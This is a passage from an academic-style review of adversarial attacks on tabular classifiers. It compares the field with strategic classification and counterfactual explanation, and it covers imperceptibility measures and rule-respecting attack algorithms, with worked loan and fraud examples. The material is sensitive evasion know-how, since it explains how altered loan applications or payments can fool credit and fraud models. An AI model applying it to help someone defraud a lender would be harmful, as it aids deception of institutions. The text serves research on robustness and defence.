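Surveys of adversarial machine learning included text well before tables. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists textfool, a program that attacks text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. The title of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) leaves out tables. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) refers readers to separate surveys of attacks on images, graphs and text, and to a library that covers images and graphs. Graphs, which represent networks of linked items, are hardly more common than tables in business data, yet they had a survey and a software library first.

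Interest then shifted to large language models. DecodingTrust, a benchmark that includes attacks on them, appeared in 2023, a year before Tabular Bench, and much of the newest work on the Waseda list concerns them. Researchers wrote these papers even though the open-source tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied still offer only limited support for language. That is more evidence that a lack of infrastructure is not the main reason tabular data has been studied less.

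Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that this shift drew attention away from tables after 2021, but say only that it "may have contributed". The dates fit loosely. ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public, came out in November 2022, so it cannot have caused a levelling-off that began in 2021. Earlier language models may have played a part. The review dates each paper by its first preprint where there is one, so publication delays do not explain the discrepancy.

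The number of tabular papers also fell by only one between 2021 and 2023, which is too small a drop to show that many researchers left for language models. Language models may instead have attracted newcomers who would otherwise have considered tables, which would hold the number of tabular papers steady while the rest of the field grew. Finding out would require tracking what the researchers who wrote the tabular papers published next, which nobody has done. In any case, the shift to language models cannot explain the original gap, since images were already studied far more than tables in the 2010s.

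### Manipulated tables under other names

This history covers work that its authors described as adversarial. Other researchers, in computer science that draws on economics, in model explanation and in computer security, have studied people who change their own rows to get a better decision. If their work is the same research under other labels, tables have been neglected less than they appear to have been.

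The nearest relative of the 2004 game is strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out in *Strategic Classification* (2016). A decision-maker, such as a lender, announces a rule f that gives +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. An applicant with row x sees the rule and moves to

Δ(x) = the row x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change. Turning a rejection into an approval is worth 2, so an applicant pays up to that amount and no more. The lender knows that this will happen and chooses f so that f(Δ(x)) agrees with h(x), the correct decision for the original row, as often as possible. Suppose that reliable borrowers tend to have two bank accounts and the lender approves everyone who has two. If opening an account costs 0.1, every applicant with one account will open another, and the column will stop distinguishing reliable borrowers from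 unreliable ones.

Like Dalvi's spammer, the applicant weighs the gain from a change against the effort or expense of making it. The main difference is that only malicious rows change in the 2004 game, while in strategic classification honest applicants adjust their rows too, and a rule designed to stop manipulation may burden them. The order of moves also differs, since in strategic classification the decision-maker commits to a rule first. The most important difference for any count of papers is that research on strategic classification usually produces a better rule or a theorem about one, while evasion research more often produces an algorithm that finds weaknesses in an already trained model. A review limited to new attacks, like that of Dyrmishi and colleagues, would rightly leave out most strategic classification.

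Some theorists have joined strategic classification with adversarial machine learning. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2021), Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues let people differ in how much they want each outcome. Their model reduces to ordinary strategic classification when everyone wants approval equally, and to the adversarial problem when the person behind each row wants whatever label is wrong. In experiments, Kireev and colleagues attack tabular models with an adversary that compares costs with gains, which again brings evasion research close to the strategic model.

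Research on the older game also continued under its original name, adversarial classification. *Adversarial classification* (2018) extends the approach of Dalvi and colleagues with methods from risk analysis. It gives the example of fraudsters who learn to replace one huge transaction with many small ones and do not care that the change is plainly visible.

Counterfactual explanation starts from the interests of the person whom the model has judged. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Instead of describing how a model works, the explanation states a small change that would have altered the result: the bank would have approved the loan had the applicant's income been 45,000 euros instead of 42,000. To find such a change, they search for the row x′ that minimises

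λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output, d is a distance between rows, and λ sets how strongly the search insists on reaching y′. Szegedy and colleagues had minimised

c · ‖x − x′‖² + L(x′, t),

where L is the loss for a target label t. Both expressions add a distance to a penalty for missing the desired answer. Wachter and colleagues even adapted their distance to tables by dividing the change in each column by a measure of how much that column usually varies. They did this two years before the first general paper on tabular attacks.

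The same row can nevertheless be a good explanation and a failed attack. An applicant whose income really rises to 45,000 euros may deserve the loan, and approving it would then be correct, whereas an adversarial example must make the model give a wrong answer. Work on recourse studies what a rejected person can actually do to obtain a different decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) restricts the search to changes that a person can make, which excludes lowering one's age. An attack on tables has to respect similar limits. But a lender that offers recourse wants a short, honest route to approval, while one worried about evasion wants every successful route for a false application to be long. A defence that makes all changes less effective may therefore obstruct honest applicants as well.

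Researchers have noticed the overlap here too. Cartella and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Hashemi and Fathi that treats adversarial examples on tables as counterfactuals and uses them to explain the model. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) identifies conditions under which standard methods from the two fields produce the same altered row. Kireev and colleagues list redress for people harmed by a classifier among the positive uses of adversarial examples. The techniques are similar enough that a result in one field can often be useful in the other.

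Research on intrusion and malware detection is the related work closest to adversarial research on tabular data. Real attackers want a trained model to give a wrong answer, and the formal problem is the one Biggio and colleagues stated in 2013. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) traces how later researchers used that problem, and the usual gradient-based way of solving it, to attack PDF detectors, classifiers of program files and deep networks for images. The constraints are different, however, because the altered file must still run and do its damage, and the attacker often edits the file itself, from which the system then computes the row of data. Many security tables are also more uniform than a loan application, with hundreds of keyword counts or traffic measurements and few unordered categories. The findings therefore apply only partly to credit and medicine.

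Adversa's figures allow a rough estimate of how much naming matters. If malware files and network traffic count as tables, images lead by five to one instead of eleven to one, with 1,175 papers against about 230 up to the end of 2019. Even if every paper on strategic classification and recourse also counted, those subjects would have needed some 950 papers by then to close the gap, which is implausible because both were only two or three years old. Naming therefore explains perhaps half of the apparent ratio between images and tables at that date. It could explain all of the much smaller difference between tables and text.

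The turn to images may partly explain the separate names. The 2004 definition would have covered an applicant who openly opened a second bank account, or a fraudster who split a payment into ten. Neither fitted once an adversarial example meant a change too small to see.

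## Conceptual analysis: what counts as a small change to a table row

Digital images have a natural measure of a small change because every pixel value is on the same scale. A budget of 8/255 is the same size of change anywhere in any photograph. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) add in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that a small budget keeps the altered image meaningful, since the result can't be random noise.

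The Lp norm is still an imperfect guide to what people notice. Ballet and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, who found that a rotated copy of an image can look the same to people but be far from the original by an Lp norm. Other pairs of images are close by the norm but show different things. Researchers have therefore developed measures that follow human vision more closely. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on hiding triggers in tabular training data, lists two of them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and LPIPS compares a neural network's internal representations of the two images. Researchers can test such a measure by asking people whether they notice a difference between two images.

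### What a budget of 0.1 allows

Before applying an Lp norm to a table, researchers have to put columns with different units, such as euros and years, on a common scale. Suppose that in a bank's table, income has a standard deviation of 20,000 euros and a range of 500,000 euros, while age has a standard deviation of 12 years and a range of 72 years. An attacker has a budget of ε = 0.1 in the L∞ norm, which caps the change to each column separately.

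| Scaling method | Allowed change in income | Allowed change in age |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by standard deviation | 2,000 euros | 1.2 years |
| Divide by range | 50,000 euros | 7.2 years |

With the same budget of 0.1, an applicant who earns 42,000 euros could claim at most 44,000 euros under the first method and 92,000 under the second. Both methods are common. The range used in the second method also depends on the highest income in the table, so adding one person who earns 5 million euros would make the change allowed to every applicant's income about ten times larger.

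Suppose the applicant switches from employed to unemployed. Only one column changes, which is the smallest possible change by column count, but a lender would see a very different applicant. In a one-hot encoding, two entries change by 1 each, so the L∞ norm of the change is 1, ten times the budget. Raising the budget to 1 would permit the switch, but it would also let income move by 20,000 euros under the first method or 500,000 under the second. Losing a job would then count as the same size of change as an income shift of one of those amounts, although nobody chose either figure for that purpose.

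Published work contains the same ambiguity. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) standardises numeric columns and gives its main attack an L∞ budget of 0.1, as in the first row of the table. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) also standardises its columns, but describes a budget of 0.5 as half of each column's range. On a standardised column, 0.5 is half a standard deviation. For the bank's income column that is 10,000 euros, whereas half the range is 250,000 euros.

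The 2025 paper by He and colleagues also has the most direct evidence that a budget has no fixed meaning across tables. They ran two image attacks with the same budget on six datasets and counted how many altered rows a statistical test flagged as outliers. The test flagged none of the altered rows in a dataset of electricity prices, nearly all of them in one of forest types, and all of them in one of phishing websites.

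### Weighting columns by importance

Ballet and colleagues proposed the first repair in 2019. They imagine a rejected loan applicant who files false information that an expert might check. The expert will look closely at income and age, so the applicant should alter columns that the expert is likely to ignore, such as the number of pets. If r is the list of changes and t the label that the attacker wants, their algorithm, LowProFool, minimises

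g(r) = L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖ₚ.

The first term is the model's loss for the label t, which falls as the model comes closer to giving that answer. The second is the size of the change to the row, with each column's change multiplied by an importance weight from the list v. The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying inconspicuous. LowProFool follows the gradient of g in steps and keeps each column within the range seen in the data. It returns the row with the smallest weighted change among those that change the model's answer.

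The group assumed, without asking any experts, that experts pay most attention to columns that correlate strongly with the outcome, and it set the weights from those correlations. It then attacked neural networks trained on four public credit datasets and compared LowProFool with DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Because the data excluded unordered categories, the attacks could not change someone from employed to unemployed.

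| Dataset | LowProFool | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| Lending Club loans | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% |

LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's by the ordinary L2 norm, but smaller after weighting. Since LowProFool minimises the weighted size and DeepFool does not, this result shows that LowProFool works as intended, but it is weak evidence about whether a loan officer would notice the changes. On the Australian data, even the weighted change was about four times the distance between a typical row and its nearest neighbour.

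Later work casts doubt on Ballet and colleagues' view that FGSM's poor results showed the limits of an image method. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reported success rates of 77% to 81% for FGSM on German Credit, though they used different models and kept the categorical columns. LowProFool has done worse when tested by other researchers. When Simonetto and colleagues ran it on Lending Club data and required altered rows to obey the rules between columns, it lowered one neural network's accuracy from 69.5% to 69.2% and left that of four others unchanged.

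### Seven properties instead of one distance

The 2024 paper by He and colleagues argues that no single distance can capture whether a change to a row is noticeable. It proposes seven properties, four with formulas and three that someone has to judge case by case.

| Property | Requirement | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The row moves only a short distance | L1, L2 or L∞ norm of the change |
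| Sparsity | Few columns change | Number of changed columns |
| Deviation | The row still fits the overall pattern of the data | Mahalanobis distance, which allows for columns that vary together |
| Sensitivity | Columns that normally vary little stay almost fixed | Sum of the changes, each divided by its column's standard deviation |
| Immutability | Fixed attributes such as race stay the same | Inspection |
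| Feasibility | Each value stays within a realistic range | Inspection, with knowledge of the domain |
| Interdependency | Related columns stay consistent | Inspection, with knowledge of the domain |

Feasibility has a narrower sense here than usual, because He and colleagues list rules between columns separately. *TabAttackBench* later adopted the four numerical measures.

The formula for deviation doesn't quite match its purpose, because it measures the altered row's distance from the original row rather than from the rest of the data. A row that moves from the edge of the data towards the middle therefore scores as badly as one that moves equally far away from the middle.

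He and colleagues compared five attacks on five datasets, which cover income, credit, reoffending, diabetes and breast cancer. FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps, both had an L∞ budget of 0.3. DeepFool, LowProFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack had no budget and searched for the smallest change that would work. The targets were two linear models and a small neural network. These are the results for the neural network on the diabetes data, which has eight columns, all numeric:

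| Attack | Success rate | Columns changed | L2 distance | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.7% | 7.5 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 1.75 |
| PGD | 72.7% | 7.6 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.77 |
| DeepFool | 72.7% | 7.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| LowProFool | 72.7% | 7.6 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1.19 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 71.9% | 8.0 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The attacks probably worked nearly every time, even though the success rates look moderate. The network classified 75.3% of unaltered rows correctly, which is close to the attacks' success rate, and success rates on the other datasets were also close to the models' accuracy. The two would match like this if the attacks flipped almost every answer, including those that were already wrong.

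He and colleagues conclude that attackers must trade success against imperceptibility. The Carlini and Wagner attack usually made the smallest changes but succeeded on only 5% to 26% of rows against one of the linear models. The trade-off isn't universal. In the table above, the same attack's success rate was less than one percentage point below FGSM's, and it moved rows about a quarter as far.

All five attacks changed nearly every numeric column, much as an image attack changes every pixel. FGSM and PGD never changed race or sex, but only because their budget was too small. A budget of 0.3 can turn the code (1, 0) into (0.7, 0.3), which is still closer to the original category. DeepFool, which has no budget, changed race in 648 of 6,513 rows when it attacked the neural network trained on income data.

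Some problems are visible in individual rows but not in the averages. In the reoffending data, DeepFool turned an 80-year-old with no previous offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age category at "Greater than 45". In the diabetes data, LowProFool raised one patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1 and glucose from 74 to 199. These two columns have the most influence on the model's prediction, so LowProFool's weights should have kept the changes to them small.

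### Recent proposals

In their 2025 paper, He and colleagues try to make altered rows resemble real ones by changing them indirectly. They train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and then reconstructs the row from it. The attack adds a change δ to the code and looks for the δ that minimises

λ · M(δ) + ‖δ‖²,

where M(δ) measures how strongly the target model still prefers the correct label for the reconstructed row. Since the autoencoder has learned to produce rows like those in its training data, the altered row should look typical as well. The "manifold" in the paper's title is the region where such typical rows lie.

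To score an attack, the group multiplies its success rate by the share of altered rows that are not outliers. On a neural network trained on census data, FGSM succeeded on 95.8% of rows, but 78.2% of the rows it altered were outliers, so it scored 20.8%. The new attack succeeded on only 51.0% of rows, but 16.5% of its altered rows were outliers, so it scored 42.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because the autoencoder that generates its rows also supplies the measurements for the outlier test.

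The method also needs a lot of data. German Credit has 1,000 rows, and the autoencoder trained on it reconstructed only 74% of categorical values correctly. The attack then succeeded on 9.4% of rows, compared with 98.7% for FGSM. Many tables in medicine and lending are no larger than German Credit.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) defines an attacker's effort as a standardised L∞ norm plus the number of changed columns. The norm prevents a huge change to any one column, and the count discourages small changes to all of them. Software can calculate both without expert advice, but the measure does not reflect how hard each column is to change, so opening a new email account and forging ten years of credit history each count as a change to one column.

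Silva and colleagues use different distances for the two kinds of column in their 2026 tool, AURORA. For numeric columns they take the straight-line distance after scaling, and for categories the number of positions that differ in the one-hot code. An altered row counts in full towards the attack's score as long as its distance stays within

threshold = 2C + Σ|median(Xⱼ)|,

where C is the number of categorical columns and the sum runs over the numeric ones. Beyond the threshold the row's weight falls, reaching one tenth at twice the threshold. Each switch between categories costs 2, so an applicant could change every categorical column at once, from employment to housing to education, and still stay within 2C. The rule screens out invalid codes and very large numeric changes, but it can't tell whether two rows could plausibly describe the same person.

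### Replacing distance with cost

Kireev and colleagues reject the search for a better distance. In their example, a fraudster submits a payment of 200 dollars from an Android phone. They ask whether a change to 201 dollars is imperceptible, or a change from Android to iPhone, and see no good answer. What the fraudster does know is how much each change costs and how much a successful payment brings in. The group therefore returns to the price lists of the early work on spam and defines the utility of an altered row x* as

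u = g(x*) − c(x, x*),

where g is the attacker's gain and c the total cost of the changes. An attacker may have a fixed budget for c, or may go ahead only when u exceeds some minimum profit.

To find such rows, the group treats the possible rows as points in a graph and links any two that differ in one column. Each link has a price. Numeric columns move along a grid of fixed values, because otherwise the number of links would be infinite. From a row v, the search scores each neighbour t by

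(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t),

where f is the model's score for the label the attacker wants. It moves to the neighbour that offers the largest gain in score per dollar and repeats the process. Since the search needs only the model's scores, it works on tree models as well as neural networks.

The experiments used three datasets: 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots; about 600,000 card payments, some fraudulent; and 300,000 home loan applications. In the payments data, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type. The greedy search found attacks on the neural network TabNet that cost on average 1.03 times the minimum. It also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a gradient attack that weighted columns by correlation, as LowProFool does.

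Without a defence, the attacker's average profit was about 10 to 125 dollars on a fraudulent payment, depending on the model, and 400,000 to 600,000 dollars on a home loan. The largest fixed budget in the loan experiments was only 10,000 dollars, so the attacker's profit on a loan depended far more on the assumed gain than on the cost of altering a row.

Counting gains also changed which defence looked best. On the loan data, adversarial training against attackers with a fixed budget did little to stop profit-seeking attackers, and some settings raised their profits. Training instead against attackers who required at least a million dollars in profit cut attack success by 40% with no loss of accuracy. On the Twitter data, deleting every column that an attacker could change was enough, and it lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%.

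The framework requires information that a defender may not have. Kireev and colleagues had to estimate the prices themselves, and they say the framework's main limitation is that a defender must also guess the attacker's budget, aims and gains. They avoided columns that depend on one another. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that applying the method to a new domain requires pricing every column by hand.

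### Whether anyone looks, and whose label counts

The two camps disagree about what stops an attacker. Ballet and colleagues argue that a false loan application succeeds only if it looks credible to an expert. Simonetto and colleagues agree that appearance still matters where staff check cases by hand, and cite earlier research with a major bank. Kireev and colleagues reply that a fraudster who can raise a payment from $200 to $2,000 and evade detection is a threat, even if the change is obvious. They have a good case for card payments, because reviewing every transaction by hand would cost too much, as Zeng and colleagues point out.

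Both views fit into the cost framework. Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's utility by the expected loss from being caught. Suppose a fraudster stands to gain 2,000 dollars, spends 50 on the changes and has a 10% chance of being caught by a reviewer and losing the whole gain. The utility is then 2,000 − 50 − 200 = 1,750 dollars. If nobody checks, the 200 dollars are not deducted. The 10% is hard to estimate because that again requires knowing what reviewers notice.

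Distance from the original row is a poor guide to that probability because the loan officer normally sees only the altered application. If an applicant who earns 42,000 euros reports 92,000, the figure looks suspicious when it doesn't fit the occupation, age or tax record. Deviation, feasibility and interdependency therefore matter far more than proximity, both to the officer and for software that looks for anomalies. Proximity matters mainly when the bank holds an earlier record of the same customer.

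The second dispute is over whether the correct label must stay the same. Kireev and colleagues drop this usual requirement and ask only that the altered row be feasible and affordable for the attacker. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found that most research on tables has ignored the question in practice.

Separating false reports from real changes makes the disagreement easier to resolve. A row describes something outside the table, whereas a photograph is itself what the model must classify. A loan applicant who actually finds a job, as a counterfactual explanation might suggest, may deserve approval. An applicant who lies about having a job is no more likely to repay the loan, so the correct label stays the same however much the row changes. Both applicants can have identical rows, so the two cases can't be distinguished by any measure of distance between rows.

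In the diabetes example, LowProFool raised the patient's glucose to 199, one unit below the level that indicates diabetes, and body mass index to 67.1. The model then predicted diabetes, and the study counted this as an error. It is an error if the new values are false, but the prediction might well be right for a real patient with those measurements.

### How language research managed without a norm

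Text also has no natural norm for measuring the size of a change, so the lack of one should have held back research on text too. Adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, much as changing one column can turn an employed applicant into an unemployed one.

Language researchers used several imperfect substitutes for the Lp norm, but none became the standard for text as the Lp norm did for images. Kireev and colleagues note that text attacks often limit the number of words or sentences that may change, which is the same idea as counting changed columns. *CatBack* lists other measures. Distances between word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, show how far a replacement is from the original word. Perplexity measures how unlikely the new text is under a language model. BLEU and ROUGE, borrowed from research on translation and summaries, count overlapping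 words and phrases.

Researchers on text also relaxed the requirement that changes go unnoticed. According to Silva and colleagues, text attacks aim to keep the text readable, and some use deliberate misspellings, which any reader can see. The remaining test was whether the text still meant the same thing, which people could easily judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues checked their attack, crowd workers classified altered news items almost as accurately as unaltered ones. This result supports only that attack and doesn't validate embedding distance or any other general measure, but it was enough for the work to proceed.

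In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues reviewed the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables and found that researchers had neither tested them on people nor compared them with one another, so they used the L2 norm with a budget of 0.5. *CatBack* still reported in late 2025 that the field had no accepted measure. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 use statistics and formulas to assess altered rows. Silva and colleagues' generous threshold shows that a formula can go wrong when nobody compares it with human judgement.

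The same word embeddings or language model can be used to measure changes to film reviews, news and emails, so research groups can reuse each other's measures for text. Most measures for tables need new work on every dataset, such as training an autoencoder, setting weights or estimating the cost of changing each column. This could have slowed research on tables and made its results harder to compare.

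The lack of an agreed metric did not stop researchers from publishing attacks on tables. Ben-Tov and colleagues list nine earlier ones. Four count changed columns, two use Lp norms borrowed from images, two weight columns by importance and one uses money. Their developers chose a measure themselves, as language researchers had done. The missing metric can explain why results on tables conflict and why so few of them apply to real reviewers. It may also have discouraged some researchers from entering the field. But text also lacked an agreed metric and attracted far more work, so this alone does not explain why tables have been studied less.

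## Algorithmic analysis: column rules and tree-based models

Image attacks assume that an attacker may change any input slightly and that the model has a useful gradient. Both assumptions often fail on tables, and researchers have blamed this for the small number of papers on tabular attacks. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) says that attacks on tree-based models are "poorly studied" mainly because such models are not differentiable. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) points to the mix of column types, the lack of research on the robustness of tree models, and the field's concentration on deep learning.

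### Rules that a row must obey

Some columns hold facts that no one can change, such as a patient's blood type. Others accept only certain values, so a row with 2.5 children is invalid. Values that are each possible on their own may also contradict each other. Mathov and colleagues give the example of a person whose year of death comes before their year of birth.

Loans provide a stricter example. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, worked out the rules behind a public table from the American lender Lending Club. One rule ties the monthly instalment I to the amount lent L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

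I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 euros at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14 euros, since (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.4308. Suppose the model assigns lower risk to lower instalments, and an attacker changes that column to 325 euros. The change is only about 2%, but it makes the row invalid because no loan has those four values. A bank could easily detect this by recalculating the instalment from the other three columns.

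To satisfy the rule, the attacker has to change another column. At the same rate and term, an instalment of 325 euros corresponds to a loan of about 9,785 euros, so the applicant has to borrow 215 euros less. Extending the loan to 37 months would also work if the lender offers that term, and the instalment would then be 324.68 euros.

An ordinary gradient doesn't account for this, because each entry estimates the effect of changing one column while the others stay fixed. At this rate and term, one euro of instalment corresponds to about 30 euros of loan, so the attacker needs the gradient entry for the instalment plus about 30 times the entry for the loan. The two entries may have opposite signs. The sum is easy to calculate for a single known formula but harder with many rules, especially when some are either/or conditions with no useful derivative.

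Simonetto and colleagues found ten rules between columns in the loan data, seven of them non-linear, and treated 19 columns as fixed. Their table of network traffic, used to detect botnets (networks of hijacked computers), has 360 such rules, and 324 of its 756 columns are fixed. They ran the image attack PGD on both datasets, ignoring the rules. It changed a neural network's answer for 22% of the loans and all of the botnet rows, but none of the altered rows were valid. Repairing the rows afterwards with a mathematical solver didn't help, because either the repaired row no longer changed the network's answer or the solver found no valid row within the budget.

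### Columns that the attacker cannot see

Banks often add engineered features to an application before running the model. For example, a bank might divide the monthly instalment by monthly income. This ratio would be 9.5% for an applicant who earns 42,000 euros a year and asks for the loan above. The applicant knows the income and the loan, but may not know that the bank calculates the ratio or how much weight the model gives it.

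*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a monitoring system that quarantines any row that breaks a rule and returns a rejection. The applicant cannot distinguish this from a rejection by the model, and so learns little from a failed attempt about what to change next.

A researcher who alters the finished row has the reverse problem. If the attack requires a ratio of 7%, the researcher must find an application that would produce it without changing the other columns. Security researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Someone who submits real applications doesn't face it, because the bank computes the ratio and it always matches the other fields. Hidden columns therefore limit what an attacker knows more than what they can submit. The attacker can still run a black-box search over the visible fields if the lender allows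 enough attempts.

Simonetto and colleagues (2021) used engineered features as a defence. The defender adds yes/no columns computed from existing ones with XOR, which gives "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. Each new column must match its formula. Genuine rows satisfy these rules automatically, but an attack that doesn't account for them will probably break some. The group found this as effective as retraining on adversarial examples. However, the defence depends on the attacker not knowing the formulas, since an attacker who knows them can craft rows that satisfy them.

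### Attacks that respect the rules

Mathov and colleagues trained a neural network to turn each row, whatever its column types, into an embedding, a list of 4 to 20 continuous numbers for which gradients are meaningful. Training pulled rows with the same label together and pushed rows with different labels apart. A one-layer classifier then made predictions from the embedding, and the two networks together served as a substitute for the target model. The attack changes the column with the largest gradient, skipping any marked as fixed, and then moves every value back to a valid one. It repeats these steps until the substitute misclassifies the row.

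On tables of loan applications, intensive-care patients and Airbnb listings, the attack succeeded against the substitute on 94% to 99.8% of 500 rows, changing between two and five columns on average. The validity check tests each column separately, so it can miss contradictions between columns. For example, an instalment of 325 euros would pass because many loans have that instalment, even if it contradicted other values in the row. The embedding reflects which values tend to occur together, which should make such contradictions rarer but can't exclude them.

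Simonetto and colleagues instead wrote the rules into the quantity that the attack tries to maximise:

loss(x′, y) − Σ penalty(x′, ωᵢ),

where each ωᵢ is a rule. The penalty is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row moves further from obeying it. For a rule a = b the penalty is |a − b|, so before any scaling of the columns, a 10,000-euro loan with an instalment of 325 euros has a penalty of 7.14. For a ≤ b it is max(0, a − b), and if a row may satisfy either of two rules, only the smaller penalty counts. This first version, C-PGD, found valid adversarial rows for just 9.85% of the loans and none of the botnet traffic.

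In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues improved the attack with CAPGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls, keeps some momentum from earlier steps, and starts once from the original row and once from a random row nearby. After each step it repairs the row by recalculating any column that a formula determines. If a step lowers the loan to 9,900 euros and the instalment to 325, the repair sets the instalment to 328.82 euros so that the next step starts from a loan that could exist.

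The repair step made a large difference on the loan data. CAPGD cut the accuracy of one neural network, TabNet, from 67.4% to 6.3%, but only to 30.4% without repairs between steps. Repairs made little difference on the phishing and hospital data. On the botnet data, which has hundreds of rules, CAPGD's gradient-based search still failed against all five networks tested.

MOEVA, the other attack from the 2021 paper, is a genetic algorithm that doesn't use gradients. It starts with many copies of the original row, then repeatedly combines rows and randomly changes the columns that are allowed to vary. It keeps the rows that do best on three measures: the model's score for the original class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty. An attack succeeds when the score falls below the decision threshold, the distance is within budget and the penalty is zero. Starting from copies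 of a valid row worked better than starting from random rows, because the search began with every rule satisfied.

MOEVA found valid adversarial rows for 97.5% of the loans and all of the botnet traffic when it attacked neural networks. It also works on tree models, though less well. Against random forests, which average the outputs of many trees, it succeeded on 5% to 42% of rows, depending on the dataset. It is also slow. The group estimates that CAPGD is 75 times faster.

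The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every row, then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed, which makes it up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. Much of the apparent robustness of the botnet-detection networks disappeared with more computation. MOEVA reduced one of the five networks to zero accuracy, and two more when it ran for ten times as many generations.

### Rules mined from data

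All the attacks by Simonetto and colleagues need a person to write down the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to remove that step with CaFA, a system that uses database software to extract denial constraints from the training data. A denial constraint lists comparisons that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. For example, one might forbid the larger of two loans with the same rate and term from having the smaller instalment. The altered row, with a 10,000-euro loan and a 325-euro instalment, would break this rule if the table contained a 9,900-euro loan with the same rate and term, which has an instalment of 328.82 euros.

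CaFA next runs a gradient attack adapted to tables. It scales each step to the column's range, rounds values in whole-number columns, and changes categories only to other valid codes. A logic solver called Z3 then adjusts the row until it obeys the mined rules. CaFA tries to have the solver change as few columns as possible, because each additional change could restore the correct prediction.

Mined rules only approximate the real ones. On a table of bank customers, the group's preferred set of 5,000 rules caught 75% of rows the researchers had deliberately made invalid, but also rejected 12% of genuine rows. A set of 3.5 million rules caught every invalid row and rejected 86% of genuine ones. Denial constraints also lack arithmetic, so they can't express the instalment formula, only consequences of it such as the one above.

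Data alone can't show whether a pattern must always hold, which is part of the difficulty. Under one of the hand-made reference rules for the bank table, students must be single and no older than 35. This rule holds for 99.8% of the rows, but a married 40-year-old student can open a bank account. A fraudster could use the kind of row that such a rule forbids.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to make the changes the system had called for on 11 real phishing pages. They built working pages that evaded their detector in up to about 55% of cases. Using the mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few columns as possible. The rules captured obvious relationships, such as that a web address can't have more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link.

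### Who supplies the rules

| Method | Source of the rules | Use on tree models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathov and colleagues | User lists fixed columns and valid values; a network learns which values go together | Indirect, through a substitute |
| CAPGD | User writes every rule | None without a substitute |
| MOEVA | User writes every rule | Direct |
| CAA | User writes every rule | Only the MOEVA stage |
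| CaFA | User gives types and ranges; software mines the rest | None without a substitute |

The algorithms are fairly general. Simonetto and colleagues ran the same code on data about loans, malware, web addresses and network traffic, changing only the list of rules. Writing that list is the hard part, because someone has to understand how each table was produced, and rules for loans don't apply to hospital records. A missing rule makes a model look easier to attack than it is, while a false one makes it look safer. Two studies of the same dataset can therefore reach different conclusions about a model's robustness only because they used different rules.

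Mining has not yet replaced this manual work. Of the 19 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues found explicitly enforcing rules between columns, 14 used rules written by hand and five extracted them automatically. Another 13 studies enforced the rules implicitly, most often by training a generative model on real rows and relying on its output to obey them. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding by Stoian and others that up to 99% of rows from such models break at least one rule.

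Researchers also disagree about how much the rules protect a model. Sheatsley and others concluded that the rules make attacks considerably harder, after valid attacks succeeded on at most 60% of rows in a phishing dataset. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% on the same data with the same kind of mined rules, which they credit to how their attack handles columns of different types. Some of the protection that earlier papers attributed to the rules was apparently due to weak attacks.

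### Why a decision tree has no useful gradient

Consider a tree with a single split that estimates the chance that an applicant will repay:

f(income) = 0.2 if income is below 40,000 euros, and 0.7 otherwise.

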